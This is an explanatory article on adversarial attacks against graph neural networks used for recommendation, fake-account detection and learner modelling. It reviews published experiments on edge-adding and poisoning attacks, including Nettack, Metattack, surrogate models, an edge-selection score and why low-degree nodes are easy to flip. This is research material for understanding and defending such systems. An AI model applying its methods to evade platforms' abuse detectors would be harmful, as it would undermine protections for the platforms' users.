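# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks in social media and learning platforms

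## What are graph neural networks, and where do social and learning platforms use them?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as accounts that follow one another or learners who answer the same exercises. It computes a numerical description of each item from that item's data and the data of the items linked to it. Social platforms use GNNs to recommend friends, posts and jobs and to find abusive accounts. Education researchers build them to estimate what a learner has understood. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a deliberate change to its input or training data that makes its predictions wrong. An attacker can sometimes change how a GNN classifies an item by altering only the items linked to it, whereas with most other classifiers they have to alter the item itself.

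### Graphs, attributes and labels

A *graph* is a set of items, called *nodes*, and the links between pairs of them, called *edges*. Each node has *attributes* (many papers call them features), a list of numbers that describe it. For an account on a social network, these might be its age in days, its posts per day and a few hundred numbers computed from its profile text. The *degree* of a node is the number of edges it has.

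Suppose moderators have marked two thousand accounts as genuine or fake, and the platform wants to classify the remaining millions. This task is called *node classification*, which means predicting the class of every node when only a few classes are known. The edges help because of *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested the idea on scientific papers. In Cora, one of their datasets, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citations, and the attributes record which words each paper contains. Their model learned from 20 labelled papers in each of seven subjects and had to predict the subjects of 1,000 others.

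A learning platform's data can form a graph whose nodes are learners, exercises and concepts. Each recorded answer is an edge between a learner and an exercise, marked right or wrong. Other edges link exercises to the concepts they practise, such as adding fractions. Homophily is a less reliable assumption in this graph, because two learners who attempted the same twenty exercises are close together even if one got them all right and the other got them all wrong.

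### One step of the calculation

A GNN works in layers, and each layer performs one round of *aggregation*, the step that combines a node's representation with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling has the simplest rule of the standard models:

$$H' = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} H W\right)$$

$H$ is a table with one row of numbers per node; in the first layer, those rows are the nodes' attributes. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, a 1 in every diagonal position, and 0s elsewhere. The diagonal 1s are *self-loops*, which include each node's own data in the sum. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of $A$, which equal each node's degree plus one. $W$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ adds a non-linearity, typically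 ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $H'$ is the new table.

For a single node $i$, the rule is a weighted sum. The layer divides the row of each neighbour $j$, and of $i$ itself, by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is the row total, and adds the results.

Four accounts are enough to do this by hand. Ana has links with Ben and Cem, and Cem has a link with Dia. (The rule expects edges without a direction, so a follow counts both ways.) The only attribute is the share of an account's posts that are advertisements. With $W$ set to 1, and no negative numbers for ReLU to remove, one layer gives:

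| Account | Attribute | $d$ | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 0/3 + 0/√6 + 0.9/3 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0/2 + 0/√6 | 0 |
| Cem | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9/3 + 0/3 + 1/√6 | 0.71 |
| Dia | 1 | 2 | 1/2 + 0.9/√6 | 0.87 |

Ana has never posted an advertisement, but her value is now 0.30, all of it from Cem. Ben's value is still 0 because Cem is two edges away from him. A second layer carries Cem's influence to Ben through Ana and raises Ben's value to 0.30/√6, or 0.12. Dia is three edges from Ben and has no effect on him until a third layer. In general, a model with $k$ layers computes a node's value using only information from within $k$ edges of that node.

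The divisor makes links to accounts with many links count for less. If Cem had 99 links instead of two, his contribution to Ana would fall from 0.30 to about 0.05. This calculation is usually called "degree-weighted averaging", which is close enough, although the result is not strictly an average because Ana's weights add up to 1.07 and Ben's to 0.91, not 1.

To classify nodes, Kipf and Welling stack two such layers. With $\hat{A}$ short for $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ and $X$ for the table of attributes, the whole model is

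$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W_0\right) W_1\right)$$

where softmax turns each node's final row into probabilities for the classes. Training adjusts $W_0$ and $W_1$ until the probabilities fit the labelled nodes. Only labelled nodes count towards the error, but the attributes and edges of unlabelled nodes enter the sums too, so an account that no moderator has ever looked at still has some influence on what the model learns.

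Two other standard models aggregate neighbours differently. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull et al., 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which computes each neighbour's weight from the representations of the node and that neighbour, whereas the GCN sets it by node degree. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which summarises a random sample of a node's neighbours and concatenates the summary with the node's own representation instead of blending the two immediately.

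In symbols, with $\|$ for placing two lists of numbers end to end, the GAT rule is

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\Big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)\Big)$$

where $a$ is a further list of trained weights, LeakyReLU is a ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and the $\alpha_{ij}$ for one node add up to 1. The GraphSAGE rule is

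$$h_i' = \sigma\big(W\,[h_i \,\|\, \mathrm{AGG}(\{h_j\})]\big)$$

where AGG may be a mean, a maximum or something more elaborate. In the example, a GAT could give Cem almost all of the weight in Ana's sum or almost none. GraphSAGE with a mean would record two numbers for Ana, her own 0 and her neighbours' 0.45, and leave it to $W$ to decide how much each matters.

GraphSAGE also made graph neural networks more practical for platforms. The original GCN needed the complete graph during training, which is awkward for a service where new accounts and posts arrive every second. Hamilton and colleagues trained a function that combines information from a node's neighbours, then applied it to nodes that were absent in training. In one test, they used it to sort new Reddit posts into the communities they came from. GraphSAGE samples a fixed number of neighbours (25 and 10 for the two layers in their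 experiments), so an account with a million followers takes no more computation to process than one with fifty.

### Recommendation on social platforms

Pinterest published the best-known early deployment. Its users save images, called pins, to themed boards. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) describes PinSage, a GNN that ran on a graph of 3 billion pins and boards with 18 billion edges. It gives each pin an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar pins close together, and Pinterest recommends nearby pins. PinSage outperformed the alternatives in A/B tests, which compare users who get the new system with users who do not. A later Pinterest model, *MultiBiSage* (2022), was trained on six graphs that also covered actions such as following and adding to a shopping cart. It outperformed the version of PinSage then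 in service on offline metrics, which are a weaker test than live use.

*LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger system at LinkedIn, with a combined graph of up to a hundred billion nodes and several hundred billion edges. Some edges record a single action, such as a member liking a post. Others record a member's history of engaging with a particular author, or the job a member holds. The model follows the GraphSAGE pattern. A/B tests showed gains of about 1% in how often job applicants hear back, 2% in clicks on advertisements and 0.1% in weekly active users from recommendations of people to connect with. These gains are small but worth having for a service with more than a billion members.

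Most members in LiGNN's graph have few links, so the model has few neighbors from which to aggregate information. LinkedIn therefore adds artificial edges from sparsely linked members to about 50 well-connected ones with similar profiles, as measured by embeddings that a language model computes from the profile data. On such a platform, an attacker who rewrites a profile can change the graph's edges as well as the member's attributes.

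*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, uses for all its GNN work, on graphs of up to hundreds of millions of nodes and tens of billions of edges. The paper reports more than 35 launches in two years across friend recommendation, content recommendation and advertising. It also lists spam and abuse detection, a use of GNNs that few platform operators have reported.

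The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. The figures do establish that GNNs run at this scale in live products, and they give some idea of which kind. Bahi (2026), in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, judges that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed, and LinkedIn's choice of a 2017 design is consistent with that. At LinkedIn and Snap, the GNN's embeddings go into other models, which combine them with many other signals to decide what users see. An experiment that shifts the output of a GNN in isolation may therefore overstate how much the recommendation would change.

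### Finding abusive accounts

Platforms have reason to use the graph against fake accounts because anyone can write a plausible profile, but connections to real people are harder to get. The person who receives a friend request decides whether to accept it (survey, *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, 2025).

Facebook has built several systems on this reasoning. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes the most thoroughly documented one, DEC, which had run for more than two years by then. DEC computes over 20,000 numbers for each account from its direct and indirect neighbours. It relies on quantities such as how many friend requests an account's friends send, because a spammer controls only their own requests. A neural network first learns from a large set of rough labels generated by automatic rules, and a second model then learns from a small set of careful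 human labels. Facebook estimates that DEC cut the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what its other defences had already caught. It also reports no sign that attackers adapted to DEC over the evaluation period, which is encouraging, though it is the company's own observation.

DEC is not a GNN, because engineers specified how to combine the neighbours' data, whereas a GNN learns this from examples. Xu and colleagues wrote that they were experimenting with GNNs and had run into many technical problems at Facebook's scale.

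The same caution applies to *TIES*, in which Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) present a Facebook model for misinformation, fake accounts and payment risk and call it production ready. The model starts from embeddings that place linked entities close together, without aggregating attributes, and then processes the sequence of who did what to a post or account. On 130,000 posts, roughly a tenth of them misinformation, using interactions alone did worse than using only a post's text and images, by about 0.10 to 0.12 in the area under the precision-recall curve (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks true cases first). Combining the two beat the content model by 0.04 to 0.05.

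Methods that look for poorly connected accounts fail on new accounts, which have few connections of any kind. *Friend or Faux* (2020) deals with fake accounts that have passed Facebook's checks at registration but do not yet have enough friends to do damage. Its method, which Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) presents for a general audience, uses the accounts' friend requests. Real users reject requests from fake accounts more often than requests from real ones, and some users are much better than others at telling them apart. A rejection from one of these users is therefore stronger evidence that an account is fake than a rejection from somebody who rejects nearly everyone.

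Platform operators have documented their use of GNNs well for recommendation but sparsely for abuse detection, where Facebook's published systems use the graph without GNNs. Results from attacks on GNN-based bot detectors therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a system like DEC.

### Models of learners

*Cognitive diagnosis* estimates how well each learner has mastered each concept. It uses a record of learners' answers and a table, usually drawn up by experts, of which concepts each exercise involves. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so training adjusts the estimates until they predict the recorded answers.

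Shao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Heterogeneity and Uncertainty for Graph-based Cognitive Diagnosis Models in Intelligent Education*, give a recent version. Their model computes a mastery level $a$ for the learner and a difficulty $d$ for the exercise, both per concept, and forms

$$p = Q \odot (a - d) \times h$$

where $Q$ has a 1 for each concept the exercise involves and a 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $h$ is the exercise's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong learners from weak ones. A learner with mastery 0.8 who meets an exercise of difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2 gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on that concept. A small neural network turns these values into the probability of a right answer.

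The model uses the GNN earlier, to improve the representations from which it computes mastery and difficulty. The GNN applies the GCN's square-root weighting to two separate graphs, one of right answers and one of wrong answers, so that it doesn't group learners who did the same exercises with opposite results. Another component drops edges it estimates to be unreliable, because a right answer may be a lucky guess and a wrong answer may be a slip. This component was designed for ordinary noise, but a deliberately false answer would reach the model through the same kind of edge.

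*Knowledge tracing* uses a learner's exercises and results so far, $(e_1, r_1), \dots, (e_t, r_t)$, to predict the probability that the learner will get the next exercise, $e_{t+1}$, right. The estimate changes with every answer, and a tutoring program can use it to choose the next exercise. In graph-based versions, exercises and concepts are nodes, and an answer about adding fractions can change the prediction for an exercise on subtracting them that the learner has never seen. Course recommendation is closer to what Pinterest and LinkedIn do. Learners and courses are nodes, enrolments are edges, and the model predicts missing edges to find courses the learner would like to take.

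Operators of the social-media systems PinSage, LiGNN, GiGL and DEC have reported using them on live platforms, but not all of these learning methods have comparable evidence. The model of Shao and colleagues is a research prototype tested on three datasets of recorded answers. It improved on the best earlier methods by a little over 1% on a measure of whether learners with higher estimated mastery answer better. Such results don't show how many learners currently depend on a GNN, which only the companies that run the platforms could document.

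### The vocabulary of attacks

Most of the terms that researchers use for attacks fit around one formula. Write $f_\theta(A, X)$ for a model with trained weights $\theta$ that reads edges $A$ and attributes $X$. The attacker looks for altered versions $A'$ and $X'$ that solve

$$\max_{A',\,X'} \; L\big(f_\theta(A', X')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{change}(A', X') \le b$$

$L$ measures how well the attack succeeds, and $b$ is the *budget*, which limits how much the attacker may change, such as five edges or a maximum distance by which the attributes may move. The budget is a proxy for how difficult and how noticeable the changes would be. In the example above, a budget of one edge lets the attacker add a link between Ana and Dia, which raises Ana's value from 0.30 to 0.55 without changing her posts.

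In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes the model's input at prediction time, after training, so $\theta$ stays fixed. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker changes the data before training, so $\theta$ depends on $A'$ and $X'$. Poisoning attacks are harder to compute because testing each candidate change in principle requires retraining the model, but the damage can last after the attacker has gone. The distinction is less clear for a GCN in its original form, because the model trains on the same graph for which it later makes predictions.

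*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the common definitions for the attacker's aim and knowledge. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, while in an *untargeted* attack any wrong output will do. The two are the same if the only classes are genuine and fake, because there is only one wrong answer. Papers on graphs often use "targeted" in another sense, for an attack on one chosen node rather than one that lowers accuracy across the whole graph.

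A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate which small change increases its error most. A *black-box* attacker sees at most the model's outputs and has to rely on rules of thumb or repeated trials. On a social platform, this attacker may see little more than whether an account is removed. A *grey-box* attacker knows part of the model or has some of its training data. Attackers without white-box access can train a *surrogate*, their own stand-in for the real model, work out the changes on it, and then make the same changes on the platform. This works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

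## Why can a few changes to a graph alter a prediction?

In a two-layer GCN, adding one well-chosen edge can usually change the prediction for a node. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained the model on Cora and on Citeseer, another graph of scientific papers, and then kept its weights fixed. For each paper, they tried every possible addition or deletion of one of its edges and checked whether the predicted subject changed. Adding an edge could change it for 79.57% of the papers in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Deleting an edge could change it for about 14% in both graphs, and only for papers where adding an edge also could.

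These are worst-case figures. A paper in Cora had almost 2,500 possible new neighbours, and an attack counted as a success if any one of them changed the prediction, so an attacker who cannot see the model would succeed less often. Papers that were neither odd nor isolated were also at risk. One paper whose prediction changed had 12 links, and every paper within two edges of it was on the same subject.

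### How far a change travels

Because each layer aggregates values from neighbours, an attacker's change can reach a target from as many edges away as the model has layers, just as Cem's advertisements reached Ben through Ana. This can happen even if the attacker leaves the target's own links unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe such indirect attacks as cascading failures, in which the change distorts a neighbour's representation in one layer and the next layer adds the distorted values to the target's. The influence normally weakens on the way, as it did between Ana and Ben, because every layer also mixes in values from other neighbours.

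Adding layers to a GCN did not consistently lower its accuracy under attack in tests by Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), even though deeper models take in data from further away, which might make them easier to attack. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* tested GCNs with two, three and four layers against Metattack, a poisoning attack that changes edges across the whole graph to lower a model's overall accuracy. With a tenth of Cora as training data, accuracy after the attack rose with depth and then fell. When the deeper models also got more training data, accuracy rose with depth on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust if they have enough data. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because a model that is better at the task to begin with will also tend to score higher after an attack.

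### Why an average is easy to move

Suppose a model classifies a node by averaging its score with its neighbours' scores, without the GCN's degree weights. A positive average means "genuine" and a negative one means "fake". If a node and its three neighbours each score +1, an attacker who links the node to accounts scoring −1 needs five of them to change the prediction. Four bring the average to 0, and the fifth brings it to (4 − 5)/9, or about −0.11. If the attacker can find an account scoring −10, one link is enough, because the average becomes (4 − 10)/5, or −1.2.

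With 100 original neighbours, the scores add up to 101. The attacker now needs 102 new neighbours at −1, or 11 at −10. In general, a node with $n$ neighbours, all at +1, flips once the attacker adds more than $(n+1)/c$ neighbours at $-c$, so an attacker with fewer accounts can make up for it by finding ones with more extreme scores.

Statisticians measure this weakness with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from where it was. For a function $f$ that combines $N$ values, and an attacker who adds $m$ more, Chen and colleagues write it as

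$$\epsilon = \min_m \left\{ \frac{m}{N+m} \;:\; \sup \big| f(\text{old and new values}) - f(\text{old values}) \big| = \infty \right\}$$

For an average, $m = 1$ is enough, because one sufficiently large value can outweigh all the others. The breakdown point is therefore $1/(N+1)$, the lowest possible, which is 1/5 for the node with three neighbours and 1/102 for the node with 100. The GCN's degree weights do not prevent this, because they are all positive and a large enough value still dominates the sum. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. If the node with three neighbours gained three more at −10 or any lower value, the median of the seven scores would still be +1. This is why some defences replace the average with something closer to a median.

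Chen and colleagues use the same argument to explain why adding edges does much more damage than deleting them. Removing some values from a finite set can never make its average infinite. This fits their counts, but the argument relies on infinite values, and no edge in a real graph adds an infinite value.

In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) acknowledge this gap and treat the breakdown point as a worst case. They simulated replacing a growing share of 50 random points with outliers, placed at a distance of 1,000 in one version and 10 in the other. At 10, the error cannot become very large. They also examined one node attacked by Nettack, a method that picks the edges most harmful to a chosen target. Outliers making up about a quarter of the values were enough to move the aggregate outside the region enclosed by the clean values.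 Bounded outliers can therefore do serious harm, but it takes more than one.

If the attributes are bounded so that every score must lie between −1 and +1, one new neighbour can move an average of $N$ values by at most $2/(N+1)$. For the node with three neighbours, that is 0.4, which lowers its score from 1 to 0.6 and does not flip the prediction. The attacker would have to add several neighbours to flip it. Bounds protect a node less if its score starts close to zero. Four scores of +0.2 add up to 0.8, so a single new neighbour at −1 turns the average negative.

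Limiting the range of attribute values may do little to prevent these attacks. In the Cora citation dataset, every attribute is 0 or 1, but one edge could still change the predicted class of about four papers in five. The model multiplies the attributes by trained weights before it compares classes, which can turn a modest difference in vocabulary into a large difference in score. On a social platform, some attributes, such as posts per day, have no natural upper limit. Capping them would prevent the easiest attack, in which one neighbour with an extreme value determines the prediction, but an attacker could still use many neighbours with ordinary values.

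### Why nodes with few links are easier to flip

The same arithmetic explains why a target with few links is easier to flip than one with many. Flipping the node with three neighbours took five ordinary accounts, while flipping the node with 100 took 102. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a one-layer GCN, assuming that each node's attributes simply indicate its class and that most of its neighbours belong to the same class.

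If two potential new neighbours are equally unlike the target, the one with fewer links provably has more influence. This follows from the GCN's square-root weighting, under which an account whose only link is to the target counts about seven times as much as one with 99 links. A GraphSAGE model that takes a plain mean of the neighbours does not favour accounts with fewer links.

Between candidates of equal degree, the less similar one does more harm. Fang and colleagues combine the two effects in a score for each possible new edge between a target $u$ and another node $v$:

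$$LN(u,v) = \frac{DIS(u,v)}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}, \qquad DIS(u,v) = -\sum_c h_{u,c}\,\log h_{v,c}$$

Here $h_{u,c}$ is the model's probability that node $u$ belongs to class $c$, and $d$ is one plus the number of links a node has before the new edge. $DIS$ is large when the model is confident that the two nodes belong to different classes.

Real attacks do not simply choose the least connected accounts. Wu and colleagues compared the nodes at the ends of adversarial edges with those on untouched edges. With Nettack, the average degree was 4.9 for the first group and 3.4 for the second. Randomly changed edges gave a similar contrast, 4.5 to 3.3, so much of the difference probably has nothing to do with the attacker's choice. Still, the comparison gives no sign that Nettack favours low-degree nodes. For an attacker, a dissimilar neighbour with several links may be a better choice than a similar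 one with none.

Low-degree nodes are common. In the version of Cora that Chen and colleagues used, 2,485 papers share 5,069 edges, an average of about four per paper, and the average in Citeseer is lower still. Most members in LinkedIn's graph also have few links. Geisler and colleagues single out low-degree nodes as especially hard to defend, because a handful of new edges can outnumber all the original ones. A high degree makes an attack harder but does not prevent it, as Chen and colleagues' example of a paper with 12 links shows.

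### Links between unlike nodes

Averaging over a node's neighbours is useful because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. A GCN trained on Cora learns, in effect, that a paper linked to papers on genetic algorithms is probably about genetic algorithms too. An attacker can exploit this by adding a link to a paper on another subject. Deleting a genuine link is less effective because it only removes evidence, and the remaining neighbours still indicate the right class.

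The experiments by Wu and colleagues fit this account. They measured betweenness, which is how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. With Nettack, the nodes at the ends of adversarial edges had about six times the betweenness of those on untouched edges, as one would expect if the new edges join parts of the graph that had little contact before. For random changes, the ratio was only about 2.5. It was still above 1, presumably because two papers picked at random are usually from different fields. They also cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that attributes the success of attacks mainly to connections between dissimilar nodes.

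Less is known about graphs with little homophily. Fang and colleagues restrict their results to graphs in which most neighbours share a class, noting that standard GNNs often perform poorly on other graphs and that models designed for those graphs aggregate differently. If fake accounts in some network link almost exclusively to real ones, a model may learn this pattern, and an attacker could then in principle mislead it by linking two fakes. In the graph of learners and exercises, edges connect different kinds of things, so "same class" has no obvious meaning.

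The closest measurements come from artificial graphs in which researchers control the share of each node's links that lead outside its community ($\mu$). Wu and colleagues trained GCNs on graphs with $\mu$ between 0 and 0.10 and attacked them. They report that accuracy was lowest at $\mu = 0$, peaked around 0.06 and then declined, and conclude that very regular graphs make a model less robust.

The reported numbers only weakly support this. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges, accuracy on the most regular graph ($\mu = 0$) fell by 1.4 percentage points, from 71.9% to 70.5%. At $\mu = 0.10$ it fell by 12 points, from 74.9% to 63.0%. By this measure, the most regular graph was the safer of the two. The peak is also suspicious because, at $\mu = 0.06$, Nettack left accuracy at 61% with two changes per target and at 93% with four, and a larger attack budget should not help the defender. A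 replication is needed to determine whether the peak is real.

In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of $\mu$, from 0.1, where nine links in ten stay inside the community, to 0.5, where only half do. The models sorted 1,000 nodes into communities, and each was scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its communities matched the true ones. Noise in the attributes did less harm when communities were strong. Under the heaviest shift in attribute values, the GCN still scored above 0.4 at $\mu$ of 0.1 and 0.2 but fell below 0.2 at 0.4 and 0.5. A likely reason is that when $\mu$ is low, most of a node's neighbours belong to its own community, so averaging over about 25 of them cancels some of the noise.

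Strong communities may not protect against deliberate attacks, although Goel and colleagues conclude that they protect against every kind of disturbance. The models started with higher scores when communities were strong, but the attacks removed much the same proportion of the score whether communities were strong or weak. Nettack reduced the GCN's score from 0.80 to 0.53 with strong communities and from 0.49 to 0.28 with weak ones. The absolute loss was larger with strong communities (0.27 against 0.21), but the proportional loss was smaller (34% against 43%). Metattack reduced the GCN's score by 28% and the GAT's by 19% in both settings.

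The deletion experiments by Goel and colleagues also agree with the difference that Chen and colleagues found between adding and removing edges. The GCN's score stayed fairly stable until random deletions reached 30% to 50%, and then collapsed, whereas a single added edge flipped most predictions on Cora.

Even at $\mu = 0.5$, half of a node's links stay within its own community, so these graphs provide little evidence about how attacks behave on graphs where links mostly join unlike nodes.

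### Few labels and shared neighbours

A GNN often learns from very few labels. The standard test on Cora labels about one in every 19 papers, with 20 examples for each subject. In a poisoning attack, adding a false edge to one of these labelled papers changes the numbers that the model associates with its label. Training then adjusts weights that every node shares, so the edge can affect predictions for papers far beyond the reach of the model's layers.

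There is little direct evidence on whether having few labels makes a graph neural network easier to attack. Wu and colleagues found that a GCN of a given depth performed better under Metattack on Cora, and separated the classes more cleanly, when it had more training data. This is consistent with scarce labels being part of the problem, but more data also improves accuracy without an attack. They also compared the weights of a two-layer GCN before and after an attack and found that only a small portion had changed much, so a poisoning attack need not change everything a model has learned.

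Changes at prediction time also spread, because nodes share neighbours. If an account has 100 links, each to an account that itself has 100, up to 10,000 other accounts can be within two edges of it. A two-layer model uses the first account's attributes in its prediction for each of them, so changing that one profile alters the input to up to 10,000 predictions. The effect on each is usually tiny, because those accounts have many other neighbours, and it will flip only predictions that were already close to the decision boundary. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to do general damage and does not care which accounts are affected.

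### Which architectures hold up better

If averaging is the weak point, models that aggregate differently should respond differently to an attack. Wu and colleagues attacked eight GNNs, retraining each on the altered graph. Three of their four datasets (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed) are citation graphs, and the fourth, Amazon Photo, links products that customers bought together, so none closely resembles a social network. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the models before and after Metattack changed 10% of the edges.

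| Model | Cora | Points lost | Amazon Photo | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74 → 65 | 9 | 87 → 61 | 26 |
| GAT | 76 → 65 | 11 | 92 → 71 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 66 → 60 | 6 | 65 → 49 | 16 |
| APPNP | 76 → 66 | 10 | 92 → 80 | 12 |
| AirGNN | 77 → 68 | 9 | 88 → 70 | 18 |

APPNP first makes a prediction for each node from its own attributes, then spreads the predictions over the graph while repeatedly pulling each node's prediction back towards the original. AirGNN is a related model that adjusts how much of each node's own information to keep. Wu and colleagues rate these two as the most robust and attribute this to their depending less on any single edge, which agrees with the breakdown-point argument.

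They rate GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', as highly vulnerable, but in the table it lost the fewest accuracy points of the five models on Cora, and only APPNP lost fewer on Amazon Photo. GraphSAGE's accuracy under attack was low mainly because it was already low before the attack. Someone choosing a model for a platform cares about both the accuracy under attack and the drop in accuracy, but only the drop measures the attack's effect.

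The ranking also depends on the attack, and no aggregation rule in this comparison was safest in every case. Under Nettack with two changes per target, GAT scored best on all three citation graphs. On PubMed, accuracy on the attacked nodes was 30% for AirGNN and 28% for GCN, while GAT, APPNP and GraphSAGE stayed near 77%.

The models also don't all fail on the same edges. Wu and colleagues tested attacks computed for one model on others. Attacks computed for the GAT transferred best, and most of the rest transferred weakly. All eight models summarise a node's neighbourhood in some way, but that alone doesn't make an attack on one model work well on another.

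Goel and colleagues compared three community-detection models trained on the true communities (the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) with three trained without labels. One of the unlabelled models, DMoN, looks for groups with more internal edges than chance would produce. On the citation graphs, the heaviest deletions aimed at central nodes cut DMoN's score by 50% on average, compared with 56% for GraphSAGE, 65% for the GCN and 74% for the GAT. Goel and colleagues suggest that DMoN benefits from evaluating the structure of the whole graph, which a few edges barely affect. However, DMoN generally scored lower than the supervised models before the attack.

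### When the right answer changes too

All of these experiments count a changed prediction as an error. This is usually safe for images, because a person can confirm that the altered picture still shows the same object. Nobody can check a node in a large graph that way, and the node's edges are part of the evidence about its class. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations with citations from another field, the original subject may no longer be the best label, and a model that still predicts it could be wrong.

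*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this objection. It compares the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, whose answers are treated as correct. Suppose $f$ and $g$ agree about a node in the original graph. A changed graph is *adversarial* if $f$'s answer changes but $g$'s does not. It is an *over-robust* example if $g$'s answer changes but $f$'s does not.

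Real data don't come with a $g$, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. The chance of a link is 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes. On average, a node therefore has about three links to its own class and fewer than one to the other, roughly as in Cora. A parameter $K$ sets how far apart the two classes' attributes are.

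In such a graph, each link to a member of a class multiplies a node's odds of belonging to that class by about 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If we ignore its attributes, a node with three links to class A has odds of 74 to 1 in favour of A. Adding four links to class B changes the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of B, so it is reasonable for a model to change its prediction.

The table shows the percentage of nodes for which the right answer changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to members of the other class.

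| Edges added to the node | $K = 0.1$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 14.3 |
| As many as it already had | 75.7 | 55.4 | 21.9 |
| Two more than it already had | 100 | 99.4 | 51.7 |

At $K = 0.1$ the attributes are nearly useless, and the best classifier using them alone gets 51% right. At $K = 3$ it gets 93% right. It takes more false links to change the right answer for a node when its own attributes are more informative.

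The single-edge results of Chen and colleagues mostly hold despite the objection. One edge changed the right answer for at most about 14% of nodes in these graphs, but it changed the GCN's prediction for about 80% of the papers in Cora. The comparison is rough because Cora has seven classes and consists of real papers, but the gap is wide. Experiments with budgets near or above a node's degree are much harder to defend.

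Gosch and colleagues then measured how many edge changes a model withstands relative to a node's degree, and how much of this apparent robustness is over-robustness, meaning that the prediction stays the same after the right answer has changed. They used a deliberately weak attack that links a target to members of the other class with similar attributes. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the GCN's apparent robustness under this attack, compared with 11.4% under Nettack. Every GNN they tested showed some over-robustness.

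The same GCN's predictions can thus be too easy to flip in some cases and too hard in others, as the averaging example shows. One neighbour at −10 overturns the result, while a dozen neighbours from the wrong class with attributes near +1 hardly move it, even though their class is strong evidence. An ordinary GNN uses the attributes of a node's neighbours but not their known classes. When Gosch and colleagues combined the GCN with label propagation, which passes known classes along the edges, over-robustness under the weak attack fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy. Similarly, in a test on Cora-ML, a real citation graph, predictions for papers with a single link typically withstood more than ten misleading links when the new neighbours had similar attributes. Cora-ML has no reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues can only conjecture that some of this resistance is excessive.

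How much the objection matters on a platform depends on what the class represents. The reference classifier gives the most likely class assuming nobody has tampered with the graph. If a spammer's fifty fake accounts all befriend a real person, that person is still real, although the new links might mislead even an excellent detector. But a user who starts following five gardening accounts has probably taken up gardening, so a recommender should take the new links into account. In cognitive diagnosis, a run of wrong answers should lower the estimate of a learner's mastery unless the answers were faked.

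Over-robustness also creates a security risk. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a genuine social-media account and tries to remain undetected. A model that still relies on the account's old attributes as its connections change will keep classifying the account as genuine.

The effect of adding a fixed number of edges depends on a node's degree. Three new links are a small disturbance for an account with 100, but they would make up most of the links of an account that had two, so an attack budget should at least scale with degree and stay well below it. A limit on the whole graph does not ensure this, because five per cent of Cora's edges is 263 changes and an attacker may concentrate any number of them on a few papers. Some researchers also require the attacked graph to keep its original degree distribution, but swapping the ends of pairs of edges can completely rewire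 a graph without changing any node's degree.

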